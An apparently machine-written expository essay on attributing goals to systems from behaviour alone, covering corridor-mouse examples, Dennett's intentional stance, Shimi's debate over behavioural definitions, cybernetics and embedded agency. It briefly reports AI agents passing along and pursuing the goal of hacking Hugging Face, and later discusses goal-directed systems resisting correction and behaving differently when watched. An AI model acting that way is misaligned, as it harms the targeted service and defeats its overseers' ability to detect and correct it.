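# Attributing goals to a system from its behaviour alone

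## What is being judged, and from what evidence

Goal attribution means explaining or predicting what something does by naming an end it pursues, as in "the mouse ran left to get the cheese" or "the chess program gave up a knight to win the game". In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) defines a goal attribution as a statement of the form "the goal of x is y", where x is a behaviour, a process or a whole organism and y is an endpoint. For a homing salmon, the endpoint is the stream where it was born. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and computer scientists all make such statements, but Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that nobody has an established method for making them reliably.

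Attributing goals from behaviour has become a practical matter with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks largely on their own. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that when an agent books the wrong flight, even the person who runs it asks what it was trying to do. The instructions a human gave don't reliably show what goal an agent is pursuing. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, which another AI agent had supplied.

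*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes behavioural evidence about goals, which comes from watching what a system does, from mechanistic evidence, which comes from probing its internal states. An observer with only behavioural evidence needs an exact way to describe what the system does and an exact way to state what to expect it to do if it has a given goal.

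### A mouse in a corridor

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses an example small enough to work out by hand. A mouse stands in the middle of a short corridor. Cheese lies at the left or right end, with equal probability, and the mouse can see which. The mouse moves once, left or right, and gets the cheese if it chooses the correct end.

The mouse is the *system*, a term that applies whether or not the thing observed is an agent. The corridor and the cheese are its *environment*, and moving left and moving right are its *actions*. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A policy covers situations that never come up as well as those that do, so it describes the system's behaviour completely. Two mice with the same policy behave alike whatever goes on in their heads, but people disagree about whether that makes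 them equally goal-directed.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome. MacDermott and colleagues give +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The observer chooses these numbers to express a *candidate goal*, a proposal about what the mouse is after. Doubling both numbers or adding ten to each would leave the proposal the same, since every policy would keep its rank. So only three candidate goals concern the cheese alone: getting it, missing it, and indifference.

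The *expected utility* of a policy is the average of the utilities it leads to, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. Other mice do better or worse on the same candidate goal:

| Policy | Chance of moving right when the cheese is on the right | Chance of moving right when the cheese is on the left | Expected utility |
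|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese four times in five | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Always turns right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Moves at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An observer seldom has a system's policy and usually has only its *trajectory*, which *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) defines as the sequence of the system's inputs and outputs up to a given step. Different policies can produce the same trajectory. If someone watches a mouse ten times, and each time the cheese is on the right and the mouse goes right, the record fits a mouse that always goes to the cheese and a mouse that always turns right equally well. A single run with the cheese on the left would tell them apart. Chance can also mislead the observer, since a mouse that goes to the cheese four times in five will still get there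 ten times out of ten in about 11% of such series. Arghal and colleagues faced the same problem with a language model that moved about a grid, so they let it walk each grid ten times and estimated its policy from how often it took each action.

### Behaviour over many steps

Most behaviour involves a sequence of actions, and the usual model for it is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. A reward function is a utility function that assigns value step by step.

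Suppose the corridor is now five squares long, numbered from left to right, and the mouse starts in square 3. A state consists of the mouse's square and the end where the cheese lies. The actions are still left and right. On a dry floor, moving right from square 3 leads to square 4 with probability 1. On a slippery floor, it might lead to square 4 with probability 0.9 and to square 2 with probability 0.1. The reward is 1 for reaching the cheese, which ends the run, and 0 at every other step. Many versions of the model include a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay.

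These parts are enough to calculate what each action is worth. The value of action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r + γ V(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, r is the reward for that step, and V(s′) is the value of the best action available in s′ (zero once the run has ended). One works backwards from the goal. Let the floor be dry, γ be 0.9 and the cheese lie in square 5. Square 4 is worth 1, because one move from there earns the reward. Square 3 is worth 0.9 and square 2 is worth 0.81. From square 3, then, moving right is worth 0.9 and moving left is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, and a mouse that pursues the cheese should go right.

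This prediction depends on the discount. Without it, and with no limit on the number of moves, a mouse that first goes left and then turns round does just as well as one that goes straight to the cheese, so an observer couldn't predict the first step from the goal. An observer who proposes a goal therefore has to specify how much delay matters, as well as which outcome counts.

### The idealised agent

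An *idealised agent* knows its environment fully and always takes an action with the highest expected utility for its goal. When several actions tie for best, both Orseau et al. and Arghal et al. have it choose among them with equal probability. The agent knows the present state and the transition probabilities, but not which transition will occur. If the floor of the short corridor sends the mouse the wrong way one time in ten, the best policy has an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and even an idealised mouse gets no cheese in a tenth of its runs.

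An observer can judge a system's goals more easily when the system has perfect information. MacDermott and colleagues also describe a mouse that doesn't know where it or the cheese is and can only smell which direction the cheese is in. To predict what that mouse will do, an observer must model what it could have inferred from the smells so far. Arghal and colleagues showed their language model the whole grid partly to avoid this complication. A standard search algorithm can then find the best route, and the observer doesn't have to account for the model's memory or its need to explore. They had seen language models do badly in grids with a restricted view, where the models retraced their steps needlessly. It was hard to tell in those grids whether a model was unable to reach the goal or was not pursuing it.

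Hardly any real system meets the definition of an idealised agent, but the definition is a useful starting point because an observer can use it to derive definite predictions from a candidate goal and then relax them.

### Physical and intentional stances

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its moves. The player could take the *physical stance*, working from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but the calculation would be too large for anyone to carry out. The player could also take the *design stance* and predict from knowledge of how the machine is meant to work, as people do with an alarm clock. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. That leaves the *intentional stance*,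 in which the player treats the computer as having certain information and goals, works out the most reasonable move given both, and expects the computer to make it.

The same reasoning applies to animals. Someone who sees a mouse with a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another knows which way it will go, even without experience of mice in mazes. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the general procedure. An observer attributes to the thing the beliefs it ought to have given its situation and the desires it ought to have, then predicts that it will act to further those desires. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as the evidence requires. A prediction can be useful without identifying a single action. In a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit, and narrowing the options that far is already a considerable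 success.

Almost any system's behaviour will fit some desire. Dennett gives the example of the lectern in his lecture room, which could be described as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but everybody already knew that, and Dennett chose the belief and the desire to fit. Attributing a goal to a system is justified only if it predicts something that the observer could not have predicted as easily without it.

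Orseau and colleagues apply this standard to three cases from Dennett. The first is a stone falling along a parabola. Newton's laws give that path directly, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the path unexplained, so the desire adds nothing. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. For the third case, a game-playing computer, they choose AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game go. Its policy network goes straight from a board position to a move and plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas the statement that it wants to win at go is very short. The goal is therefore the better description, even though the network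 only reacts.

The standard also helps with a marble in a bowl, a case that troubled earlier writers. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, wanted to define goal-directedness by behaviour. According to Okasha, he relied on two marks, plasticity (reaching the goal from different starting points and by different routes) and persistence (keeping to the goal despite disturbances). The marble seems to show both, since it ends at the bottom wherever one releases it and returns there after a nudge. Nagel did not want to count the marble as goal-directed, so he added a condition, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure, to exclude whatever follows from simple physical law. On Dennett's approach the marble fails, like the stone, because anyone who knows about gravity can predict where it will end up.

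The verdict therefore depends partly on who is predicting. An engineer who understands a thermostat gains nothing from giving it a goal, while someone who doesn't understand the mechanism may find the goal useful. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could calculate the movement of every particle on Wall Street and so would have no use for beliefs and desires. He asked whether stockbrokers would then have none from the Martians' point of view. Dennett answered that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact. A broker can order 500 shares through many different finger movements and sounds, all with the same effect on the market, and Martians who tracked only the particles would miss that pattern. Dennett's reply seems right about the pattern, but it doesn't settle how much a goal must add before an observer should prefer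 it. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer varies with what the observer knows and how efficiently they can apply each stance.

### Whether, which and how well

An observer may want to know whether a system pursues any goal, which goal it pursues, or how well it achieves that goal. People often confuse these questions, but the mice in the table show that their answers can differ widely. The mouse that always goes away from the cheese has the lowest expected utility, but it behaves as systematically as the mouse that always finds the cheese. Its score is low because the observer proposed the wrong goal. The mouse that moves at random and the mouse that always turns right both score 0, but a goal of reaching the right-hand end perfectly predicts the mouse that turns right, while no goal predicts the random mouse better than chance.

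Researchers have mostly studied which goal a system has. Inverse reinforcement learning methods, for example, infer the reward function that best explains a system's actions. These methods are built on the assumption that the system has a goal, so they would return a reward function even for the path of a falling stone. For this reason, Orseau and colleagues first ask whether a system is better described as an agent or as a device. MacDermott and colleagues ask to what extent a system can be seen as pursuing a goal.

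Success is the easiest of the three to measure, which may be why it is so often used in place of the others. *Math for AI safety* describes one measure, the time horizon, which is the difficulty of the hardest tasks at which an AI system still succeeds about half the time. Calculating it doesn't require a definition of "goal". But Arghal and colleagues warn that consistent failure may come from a lack of ability. A system can also succeed without pursuing the goal. If an experimenter always puts the cheese on the right, a mouse that always turns right will reach it every time without taking any notice of it.

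To judge a system's goals from its behaviour, an observer must first decide whether behaviour is the right basis, separate the system from its environment, and choose candidate goals that not every behaviour would satisfy. They must then model how a system with limited abilities would pursue each goal, and score that model's predictions against those of a description without goals. Finally, they must allow for the system's lack of skill, test the attribution in changed environments, and decide whether the remaining doubt justifies examining the system's internal workings.

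## Deciding whether behaviour is the right basis

Two mice with the same policy may work differently inside. In the corridor of five squares, a mouse can stand in any of the three middle squares with the cheese at either end, which makes six situations. Suppose one mouse works backwards from the cheese and compares the values of its two moves, while another looks up its move in a table of six entries, such as "square 2, cheese on the right: go right". Both always go straight to the cheese.

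*Goal-directedness* is how much a system behaves like something pursuing a goal. A *behavioural definition* gives the same score to systems with the same policy, such as the calculating mouse and the mouse with the table. A *structural definition* bases the score on internal parts or processes, such as a stored goal or a search through possible routes, so it could rank the calculating mouse higher.

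*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* draws on a distinction from the theory of computation to separate a system's behaviour from its mechanism. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and then accepts or rejects it. A deterministic automaton has exactly one next state for each symbol it reads, while a nondeterministic one may have several. A deterministic automaton that emulates a nondeterministic one is nondeterministic in its behaviour and deterministic in its mechanism. For example, to accept exactly those strings of 0s and 1s whose tenth symbol from the end is a 1, a nondeterministic automaton needs 11 states and a deterministic one needs 1,024. Both give the same verdict on every string, so simple machines, at least, can behave identically while working differently inside.

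### Shimi's argument for a behavioural definition

In 2020 Adam Shimi, who works on AI alignment (the problem of building AI that does what people want), argued that goal-directedness must be a property of behaviour. He started from two questions raised by Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, who had asked whether less goal-directed AI systems are inherently safer and whether they can compete with fully goal-directed ones. The answers would help people decide whether to put resources into building advanced AI that doesn't pursue goals.

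His argument runs as follows:

1. The point of measuring a system's goal-directedness is to predict its safety and its competitiveness.
2. Safety and competitiveness depend only on the system's behaviour.
3. Systems with different degrees of goal-directedness differ in safety or competitiveness.
4. Therefore, systems with the same behaviour have the same degree of goal-directedness.

Suppose that two systems behave identically but differ in goal-directedness. Premise 2 implies that they are equally safe and equally competitive, but premise 3 implies that they differ in safety or competitiveness. This is a contradiction, so systems that behave identically cannot differ in goal-directedness. The relation in premise 3 is injective, meaning that it never sends two different inputs to the same output. Shimi explicitly presented this premise as an assumption that he found intuitive.

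By "behaviour" Shimi meant a system's policy, which is everything it would do in every environment, not just what it has done. On his view, two systems with the same policy are equally goal-directed, even if one contains an enormous lookup table and the other a little man who thinks everything through. He saw this as close to Dennett's view that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts really has beliefs.

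Shimi proposed that complete behaviour defines goal-directedness, and that internal structure helps people compute it. The definition can assume unlimited computing power because it is meant to fix what the term means. Someone who has to judge an actual program can't run it in every possible environment and usually has little to go on except its code. They would study the code to find out how the program would behave, then apply the definition to that behaviour. It is a mistake, which Shimi said he had made himself, to look inside a neural network for its goals before knowing what would count as having one.

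A mathematician can prove from the internal transitions of two automata that they always agree, even though nobody could test them on all of the infinitely many possible strings.

### Whether the conclusion follows

Readers of Shimi's post soon found that premise 3 was weak. One of them compared goal-directedness with anger. Knowing whether people are angry helps to predict whether they are safe to be near, but other things matter too. Two equally angry people may differ in how dangerous they are because one is tired and goes to bed instead of starting a fight. Likewise, a furious but exhausted person may be as safe as a mildly annoyed one who is wide awake. By analogy, two systems can be equally safe without being equally goal-directed.

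Another reader gave a case closer to AI, a system that could be dangerous in the way nuclear weapons are, because it can make large, irreversible changes too quickly for anyone to stop them. Bad goals are one of several sources of danger, so a system without goals could be as dangerous as one with them.

This reader also objected to the step from "safety depends only on behaviour" to "goal-directedness should depend only on behaviour". Suppose someone wants to predict property F from property B, and F depends only on how big a thing is and not on how red it is. It doesn't follow that B depends only on size. B might be a cause of size, and redness might be among the things that make up B. In the same way, goals may cause behaviour, which in turn determines safety:

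goal-directedness → behaviour → safety

On this view, goal-directedness is internal to the system but still a good predictor of safety. Similarly, a doctor can predict a cough from an infection without defining the infection as a kind of coughing, and different infections can produce the same cough.

These objections show that the argument does not prove its conclusion. Shimi told the reader who raised the example of anger that the argument probably failed, and he accepted nearly all of the other reader's criticisms. But neither reader showed that the conclusion was false, and the one who drew the causal picture was open to a behavioural definition if someone could give better grounds for it.

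Shimi still wanted to give the same score to any two systems with the same behaviour, and a weaker argument supports him. If an observer uses the concept of a goal only to predict what systems will do, a difference that would never show in any situation is of no use. This justifies a behavioural definition for prediction, but people may talk about goals for other purposes.

Some people study goal-directedness for a different reason. The reader who drew the causal picture thought the main reason to study it was to understand humans, since alignment aims at AI that does what humans want, which presupposes that humans have goals. Shimi answered that his questions were about AI systems. The reader suggested that if Shimi was after a narrower notion, he should find another name for it. That seems fair, because a score used only to predict behaviour may leave out part of what people mean when they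 say that someone wants something. Shimi replied that he was probably after the ordinary notion after all and that a good account should also cover people, but he expected to learn more by starting with simpler cases.

Anger raises this difficulty too. The reader who introduced the example thought that a behavioural definition would miss important parts of anger, since angry people often fantasise about punching someone, and a person can pretend to be angry. Shimi replied that if he wants to know whether someone will punch him, and a pretender would act exactly like an angry person in every situation, then the pretence makes no difference to his prediction. The reply works for that purpose, but it depends heavily on "in every situation". Most pretenders stop pretending when nobody is looking, so they have a different policy from the people they imitate. The reply also doesn't show that anger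 is only a pattern of behaviour, and Shimi granted that some things people care about, such as a person's well-being, are not wholly a matter of behaviour.

### Complete behaviour and observed behaviour

Nobody has a system's complete behaviour. Shimi acknowledged that obtaining it would take a ridiculous and possibly infinite amount of computation and storage. Even if a system receives only one yes-or-no signal at each step, its action can depend on all the signals so far, so a table covering every history of 100 signals needs 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰.

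The reader who had brought up anger took this as a reason to distrust the whole thought experiment. In theory an infinite table could match a generally intelligent system, but the reader didn't see how anyone could build two such systems that always behaved alike without giving them basically the same way of thinking. The reader argued that a situation so remote from experience shouldn't shape everyday concepts, and offered an admittedly strained analogy. An engineer uses length to make sure that the parts of a rocket fit. Somebody objects that an engine and a door handle would be equally long at the speed of light, so the engineer needs a different concept of length. The engineer would be right to keep using the same concept.

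This is a reasonable objection to resting a definition on lookup tables, but it supports structural definitions less than it may appear to. If real systems that always behave alike also work alike internally, behavioural and structural definitions will rarely disagree about them, so the choice between definitions matters little. Some proofs also show that certain kinds of behaviour require certain internal structure.

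A stronger objection is that a limited record of behaviour may not reveal how a system chooses its actions. The same reader used AlphaGo as an example. AlphaGo has a value network, which estimates how good a board position is for each player. The full program searches through many possible continuations and selects moves that do well in a lot of them. A player could also use the value network without this search, choosing the move that leads to the position it rates highest, and would still play very good go. Someone who watched both versions play would find it difficult to tell that only one was searching, yet knowing this would be very useful for predicting their moves in positions the observer had not seen.

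AlphaGo is a good counterexample to the claim that watching a system is enough, but it does not refute the claim that complete behaviour defines goal-directedness. If the two versions choose different moves in some unseen position, they have different policies, and a behavioural definition can give them different scores. Knowing that one version searches is then evidence about its policy, which is the role Shimi assigned to internal structure.

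The mice illustrate this on a smaller scale. If someone lengthens the corridor to seven squares, the mouse that works backwards from the cheese can carry on as before, but the mouse with six entries in its table has none for the new squares. Watching both mice in the short corridor would give an observer no reason to expect this difference, but seeing the table would.

Part of the disagreement was about words. Shimi used "internal structure" to mean things like source code and physical brain states, while the reader meant a more abstract description of a system's workings, such as "it searches through possible games". Such a description is easier to use than millions of network weights and may be easier to reason with than a long list of actions. Shimi later came to see the reader's view as the serious alternative to his own. It holds that behaviour is what matters, but that nobody can pick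 out the relevant features of behaviour without assumptions about how the system thinks. He still disagreed, but considered his own position much less settled than before and accepted that complex properties have historically been hard to compute from behaviour alone.

Other researchers want the internal difference to count. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests, based on interventions, to distinguish systems that merely appear to have goals from mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal. The difference matters partly because people can alter systems as well as observe them. Two programs with identical policies may respond differently when a developer edits their code, because a policy covers only how a program responds to its inputs, and a code edit is not normally an input. Premise 2 can therefore be relied on only if nobody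 modifies the system or if modifications count as inputs. Looking inside a system has its own difficulties, though, and Rajcic and Søgaard find both technical and conceptual problems in the behavioural and the mechanistic approaches.

### What Shimi kept

About a year later, in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi described his earlier writing as confused and restated the view more modestly. He wrote that what people really care about is a range of behaviours, some of which would be dangerous. For example, systems with very different goals might share certain subgoals, which might lead them to resist correction. Shimi could not yet say whether a goal-directed system would show a given kind of behaviour, and he wanted a theory that would let him do so.

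Progress on this would also help anyone who prefers a structural definition. Such a definition picks out internal structures because of how systems with them behave, so its supporters need to know which behaviours they are trying to explain. This argument is better than the one from 2020 because it doesn't assume that each degree of goal-directedness corresponds to a different degree of safety. However, it only supports starting with behaviour, and leaves open what the final definition should mention.

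Shimi rejected behaviourism, the view that mental constructs are unnecessary and therefore don't exist. He favoured the intentional stance, which attributes beliefs and desires to a system. He also thought that evidence other than behaviour could be useful. He still expected that structural knowledge would probably be necessary for checking whether a system was goal-directed, and he had come to see more value in asking what beliefs a system would be justified in having, given its training data and the way it learns.

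A reader of the later post asked about deception, since a goal-directed system could temporarily adopt almost any behaviour it was capable of. Shimi answered that the system must eventually act towards its goal to achieve it, but he was not sure that anyone could detect the deception. His answer preserves the definition, but an observer may still be unable to identify the goal. Suppose a mouse ignores cheese whenever a person is in the room. Its policy includes what it does when alone, but a person watching it from the room will never see that behaviour.

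Shimi said people should try a different approach if it proved impossible or impractical to state precisely how goal-directed systems behave, but he had seen no convincing argument that it was impossible. He had earlier said that a complete formalisation seemed out of reach and that he hoped instead to split goal-directedness into components, some of which people could measure. One candidate was focus, described in *Focus* (adamShimi, 2020). Under this notion, a system can pursue a goal while being bad at achieving it.

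### The definition of 1943 and its critics

Scientists tried to define purpose by behaviour during the Second World War. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were working on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the attempt to this work. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they set out a general method for studying animals and machines in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They examine only an object's output, meaning any change it produces in its surroundings, and how that output relates to its input, meaning any outside event that modifies the object. They deliberately leave out the object's internal organisation.

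"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which the paper defines as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition. The paper argues that a clock does not, because its movement isn't directed towards a specific final condition, even though people designed it for a purpose and it runs in an orderly way.

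The definition depends heavily on the words "may be interpreted". Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that the definition was vague, and they defended the concept of purpose by turning to voluntary action. They called it a physiological fact that someone who decides to drink from a glass of water selects the purpose and not the particular muscle contractions, which then follow automatically. That may well be true, but it concerns what happens inside the person, so it is odd support for a method that sets internal organisation aside.

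In Rosenblueth and colleagues' account of negative feedback, the gap between an object's present state and its goal controls what the object does, so that signals from the goal correct its errors. An observer can look for this correction from outside. A machine that is insensitive to light may still hit a lamp if somebody has aimed it correctly, but if the observer moves the lamp during the approach, only a light-seeking machine will change course. Rosenblueth and colleagues did not require such correction for every purposeful act, however. They counted a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful, even though it is too fast for new signals from the frog to guide it.

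In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor argued that the proposal defined behaviour too broadly. If behaviour is any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, a motionless object is "behaving" whenever other things move around it. He also noted that the definition of a goal relied on the word "correlation", which was left undefined and seemed to mean any mutual relationship.

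Read that loosely, the definition counts a clock as having a goal. A wound clock runs on its own stored energy until the spring gives out, and its hands then stop in a definite position relative to the wall behind them. The definition excludes the clock only if the observer declines to interpret that position as a goal, so the criticism succeeds against the 1943 wording. Requiring feedback would exclude the clock, because it doesn't correct its course when somebody moves its hands, but would also exclude the striking snake. Almost any behaviour fits some goal, so every behavioural definition faces this difficulty unless it restricts the goals an observer may propose.

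A 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* printed Taylor's criticism, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Taylor's rejoinder. In their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that there was little in their paper to which Taylor did not "emphatically object". In a passage quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, they described a car that follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls steered it instead of a human driver.

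The difference doesn't matter to someone predicting where the car will go, as long as the two would steer alike in every situation. But Taylor pointed out in his rejoinder that people don't have to watch their own behaviour to find out what their purposes are. The driver knows what he is trying to do before the car moves. This shows that people have evidence of their own purposes besides their behaviour, but it doesn't give an outside observer another way to find out what those purposes are.

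The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a different problem in 1959, the missing goal object. The 1943 definition identifies a goal by a relation between the behaving thing and some other object or event, but that object or event may not exist. A mouse may run to a corner where there was cheese yesterday and search it, even though somebody has taken the cheese away. The mouse is plainly looking for cheese, but there is no cheese for it to be correlated with. A torpedo launched into an empty sea raises the same problem.

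A mouse may search a corner for cheese that isn't there. This rules out any definition of a goal that requires an actual relation to an actual target, but it is much less of a problem for a definition in terms of policies and utility functions. A utility function can assign a high value to getting the cheese whether or not there is any, and the mouse's policy includes what it would do if it found some. To explain why the mouse searches that particular corner, however, the observer must also suppose that the mouse believes the cheese is there. Behaviour can support that supposition, for instance if the mouse goes to whichever corner last held cheese, but the observer is then attributing both a belief and a goal, and has to test them together.

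## Drawing the line between the system and its environment

An observer who describes a system by its policy has already decided which events are the system's actions and which are part of its situation. This was easy for the mouse in the corridor, because its body has a clear boundary. Many systems have no such clear boundary, and a different goal may fit if the observer draws the line elsewhere.

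### Agents outside their environment

A *non-embedded agent* stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only on a screen and affects it only through a controller, so the game amounts to a function that turns button presses into pixels. His mind is large enough to hold every game he could be playing. Nothing in the game can reach his brain, and he never has to think about himself.

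Their formal example is AIXI, a theoretical agent described by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. At each step AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. To choose the action, it considers every computer program that would have produced its observations and rewards so far. It gives a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so a program ten bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward under those weights. Under some assumptions AIXI does reasonably well in every environment that a computer could simulate. But no computer could run AIXI, so it can never be part of one of those environments.

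The separation lets an observer plug the same policy into any environment whose inputs and outputs match. For example, an observer can put the mouse that always goes to the cheese on a dry or slippery floor, with the cheese at either end. The policy is the same in all four environments, so any difference in the results comes from the environment. Shimi's definition depends on this separation because it is based on everything a system would do in every environment.

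### Agents inside their environment

An *embedded agent* is part of the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant's example is an agent named Emmy. She is made of the same material as her surroundings, so the world can alter her and she can alter herself. She is smaller than the world, so she can't hold an exact model of it, especially one that includes a complete model of herself. She also has no fixed inputs and outputs. For example, a knock on the head can change what she does next without reaching her as an observation.

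This makes it hard to say what even a mouse would do in every environment. In one environment, the air might contain a drug that makes mice indifferent to cheese. The observer could count the drug as an input, so that the mouse has a single policy that includes wandering about when drugged. Or the observer could say the drug has changed the mouse, which now has a different policy. Counting every physical influence as an input leads to absurd results. A surgeon might rearrange the mouse's brain until it avoided cheese, and the original mouse's policy would then have to include the behaviour of anything the surgeon could turn it into. But if some influences change the system instead, the observer needs a rule for telling them apart from inputs, and can't get that rule from watching the mouse.

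To imagine the mouse in a different world, the observer must first separate it from this one. Demski and Garrabrant point out that anyone who can imagine trying different agents in the same problem has already divided the universe into an agent and "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent". They regard this division as most of the work. Sometimes there is more than one way to make it. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, the observer can treat them as two systems with one action each, or as one system whose choice moves both bodies.

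The idealised agent is also harder to define, because it has to compare the values of all its available actions. Suppose an embedded agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $10. To work out how likely a result would be if it took the $5, it might divide the probability of taking the $5 and getting that result by the probability of taking the $5. Both probabilities are zero, so the quotient is undefined. An outside observer can avoid this by treating the agent's choice as a free input and calculating what follows from each option, but nobody has a satisfactory theory of how the agent itself should do it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, set out to prove that AIXI fails as a model of embedded agency in the ways people often allege. They focused on a version of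 AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its observations.

So "everything it would do in every environment" is well defined only once someone has fixed the system's inputs and outputs and said which changes leave it the same system. Within those limits, an observer can describe an embedded system's policy as exactly as they could describe Alexei's. A behavioural definition can therefore cover what a mouse would do in corridors of many lengths, though not what it would do in every possible world.

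### One thermostat, three boundaries

Consider a wall switch that closes an electric circuit whenever the air around it is below 20°C, and a heater that runs on that circuit. The room loses 100 watts of heat for each degree by which it is warmer than the street. The heater supplies up to 3,000 watts, enough to hold the room near 20°C until the street falls to −10°C. An observer could draw the boundary of the system in at least three places:

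| System | What it receives | What it does | Where the room's temperature belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Temperature of the air around it | Opens or closes the circuit | In the environment |
| Switch and heater | Temperature of the air around the switch | Gives out heat or stops | In the environment |
| Heated room | Weather in the street | Loses heat through its walls | Inside the system |

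If the system is the switch alone, the heater belongs to the environment, and the observer may replace it with a cooler. The switch's policy stays the same, so it turns the cooler on when the air is cold, and the room gets colder still. The goal of keeping the room near 20°C predicted the switch's behaviour before the replacement but not after it. The observer can still attribute the goal "close the circuit when the air is cold", but that is hardly more than a description of the mechanism.

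If the system includes the heater, the same replacement changes the system itself, and the observer has no reason to expect the new system to have the old goal. The observer can still vary the size of the room, the weather and the draughts. Through all these changes the device gives out heat when the air is too cold and stops when it is warm enough, so the goal of keeping the air near 20°C fits well, but it doesn't specify which air. A reader of *Goal-directedness*, an essay on explaining behaviour by goals, noted that one could explain a thermostat as controlling the temperature of the room or of the whole house. Shutting the doors would help to decide between the two, because the rest of the house would go cold and the device would not respond.

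If the system is the whole room, the temperature that mattered is now inside it. The environment receives only the heat that passes through the walls, which is 500 watts when the street is at 15°C, 1,500 watts at 5°C and 2,500 watts at −5°C. Since the room gives out more heat as the street gets colder, an observer might propose that it is trying to warm the street. Another might say that it keeps itself at 20°C, as a mammal maintains its body temperature. Insulating the outside of the building would distinguish between these proposals. The street would receive less heat even though it was as cold as before, which would count against the goal of warming it.

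All three boundaries are consistent with the physics, but the observer's purpose can favour one of them. *Physical AI* (2026), which covers AI systems that act through robots and other equipment, classes software that only recommends an action as a digital agent. It holds that anyone attributing physical agency to an installation has to include the equipment that carries out the action and the measurements used to judge the result. An observer who wants to know what is heating the room should therefore include the heater in the system.

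### Agents that observers make

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that observers create agents when they draw the boundary, by deciding what to leave out. In goal-directed behaviour, many different starting states lead to the same end, as when a football that could have been anywhere in the stadium finishes in the goal. The system's entropy, which measures how many arrangements it might be in, therefore falls. Samengo argues that the converse also holds, so that whenever a wide range of starting states leads to a narrow range of final states, an observer can name the final states as the goal. A single run can't show that many starting states lead to the same end. A car that has crossed the city once may not be driving itself, and an observer would need to see it arrive from other places and through other traffic.

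The basic laws of physics are reversible, however, so a complete description of the universe always preserves the information about where things started. Entropy can fall only in a description that leaves something out. Samengo's example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that guards a small door between two chambers of gas. The demon lets molecules through only from right to left, until all of them are on the left. Three molecules can start in 2³ = 8 arrangements, since each can be in either chamber, but can finish in only one. An observer who watches only the gas sees eight possible states become one and can attribute to the gas the goal of shrinking. But the demon has had to record where each molecule was, so its memory can end in eight different states. If the observer includes the demon in the system, the eight initial states lead to eight different final states, and there is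 no longer a goal to attribute.

The same is true of the heated room. On a cold day it settles near 20°C whether it started at 10°C or 25°C, and the heat lost through the walls carries away the evidence of its starting temperature.

Many things meet this standard. Nagel's marble settles at the bottom of its bowl because friction turns its motion into heat, so the marble's entropy falls in the same sense. Samengo replies that people don't attribute purposes everywhere they could, but only when the source of the order is hidden or would take too much effort to describe. A poor attribution leads to errors. If the demon operated only on weekdays, "the gas wants to shrink" would be wrong two days in seven, and a better model would have to distinguish weekdays from weekends.

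This comes close to Dennett's test, and it limits the observer, who can't make the gas gather on the left on a Sunday by choosing a different boundary. Samengo has shown that nobody can attribute a goal without choosing a boundary. She also concludes that purposeful agents are only mental constructs of observers, but that doesn't follow.

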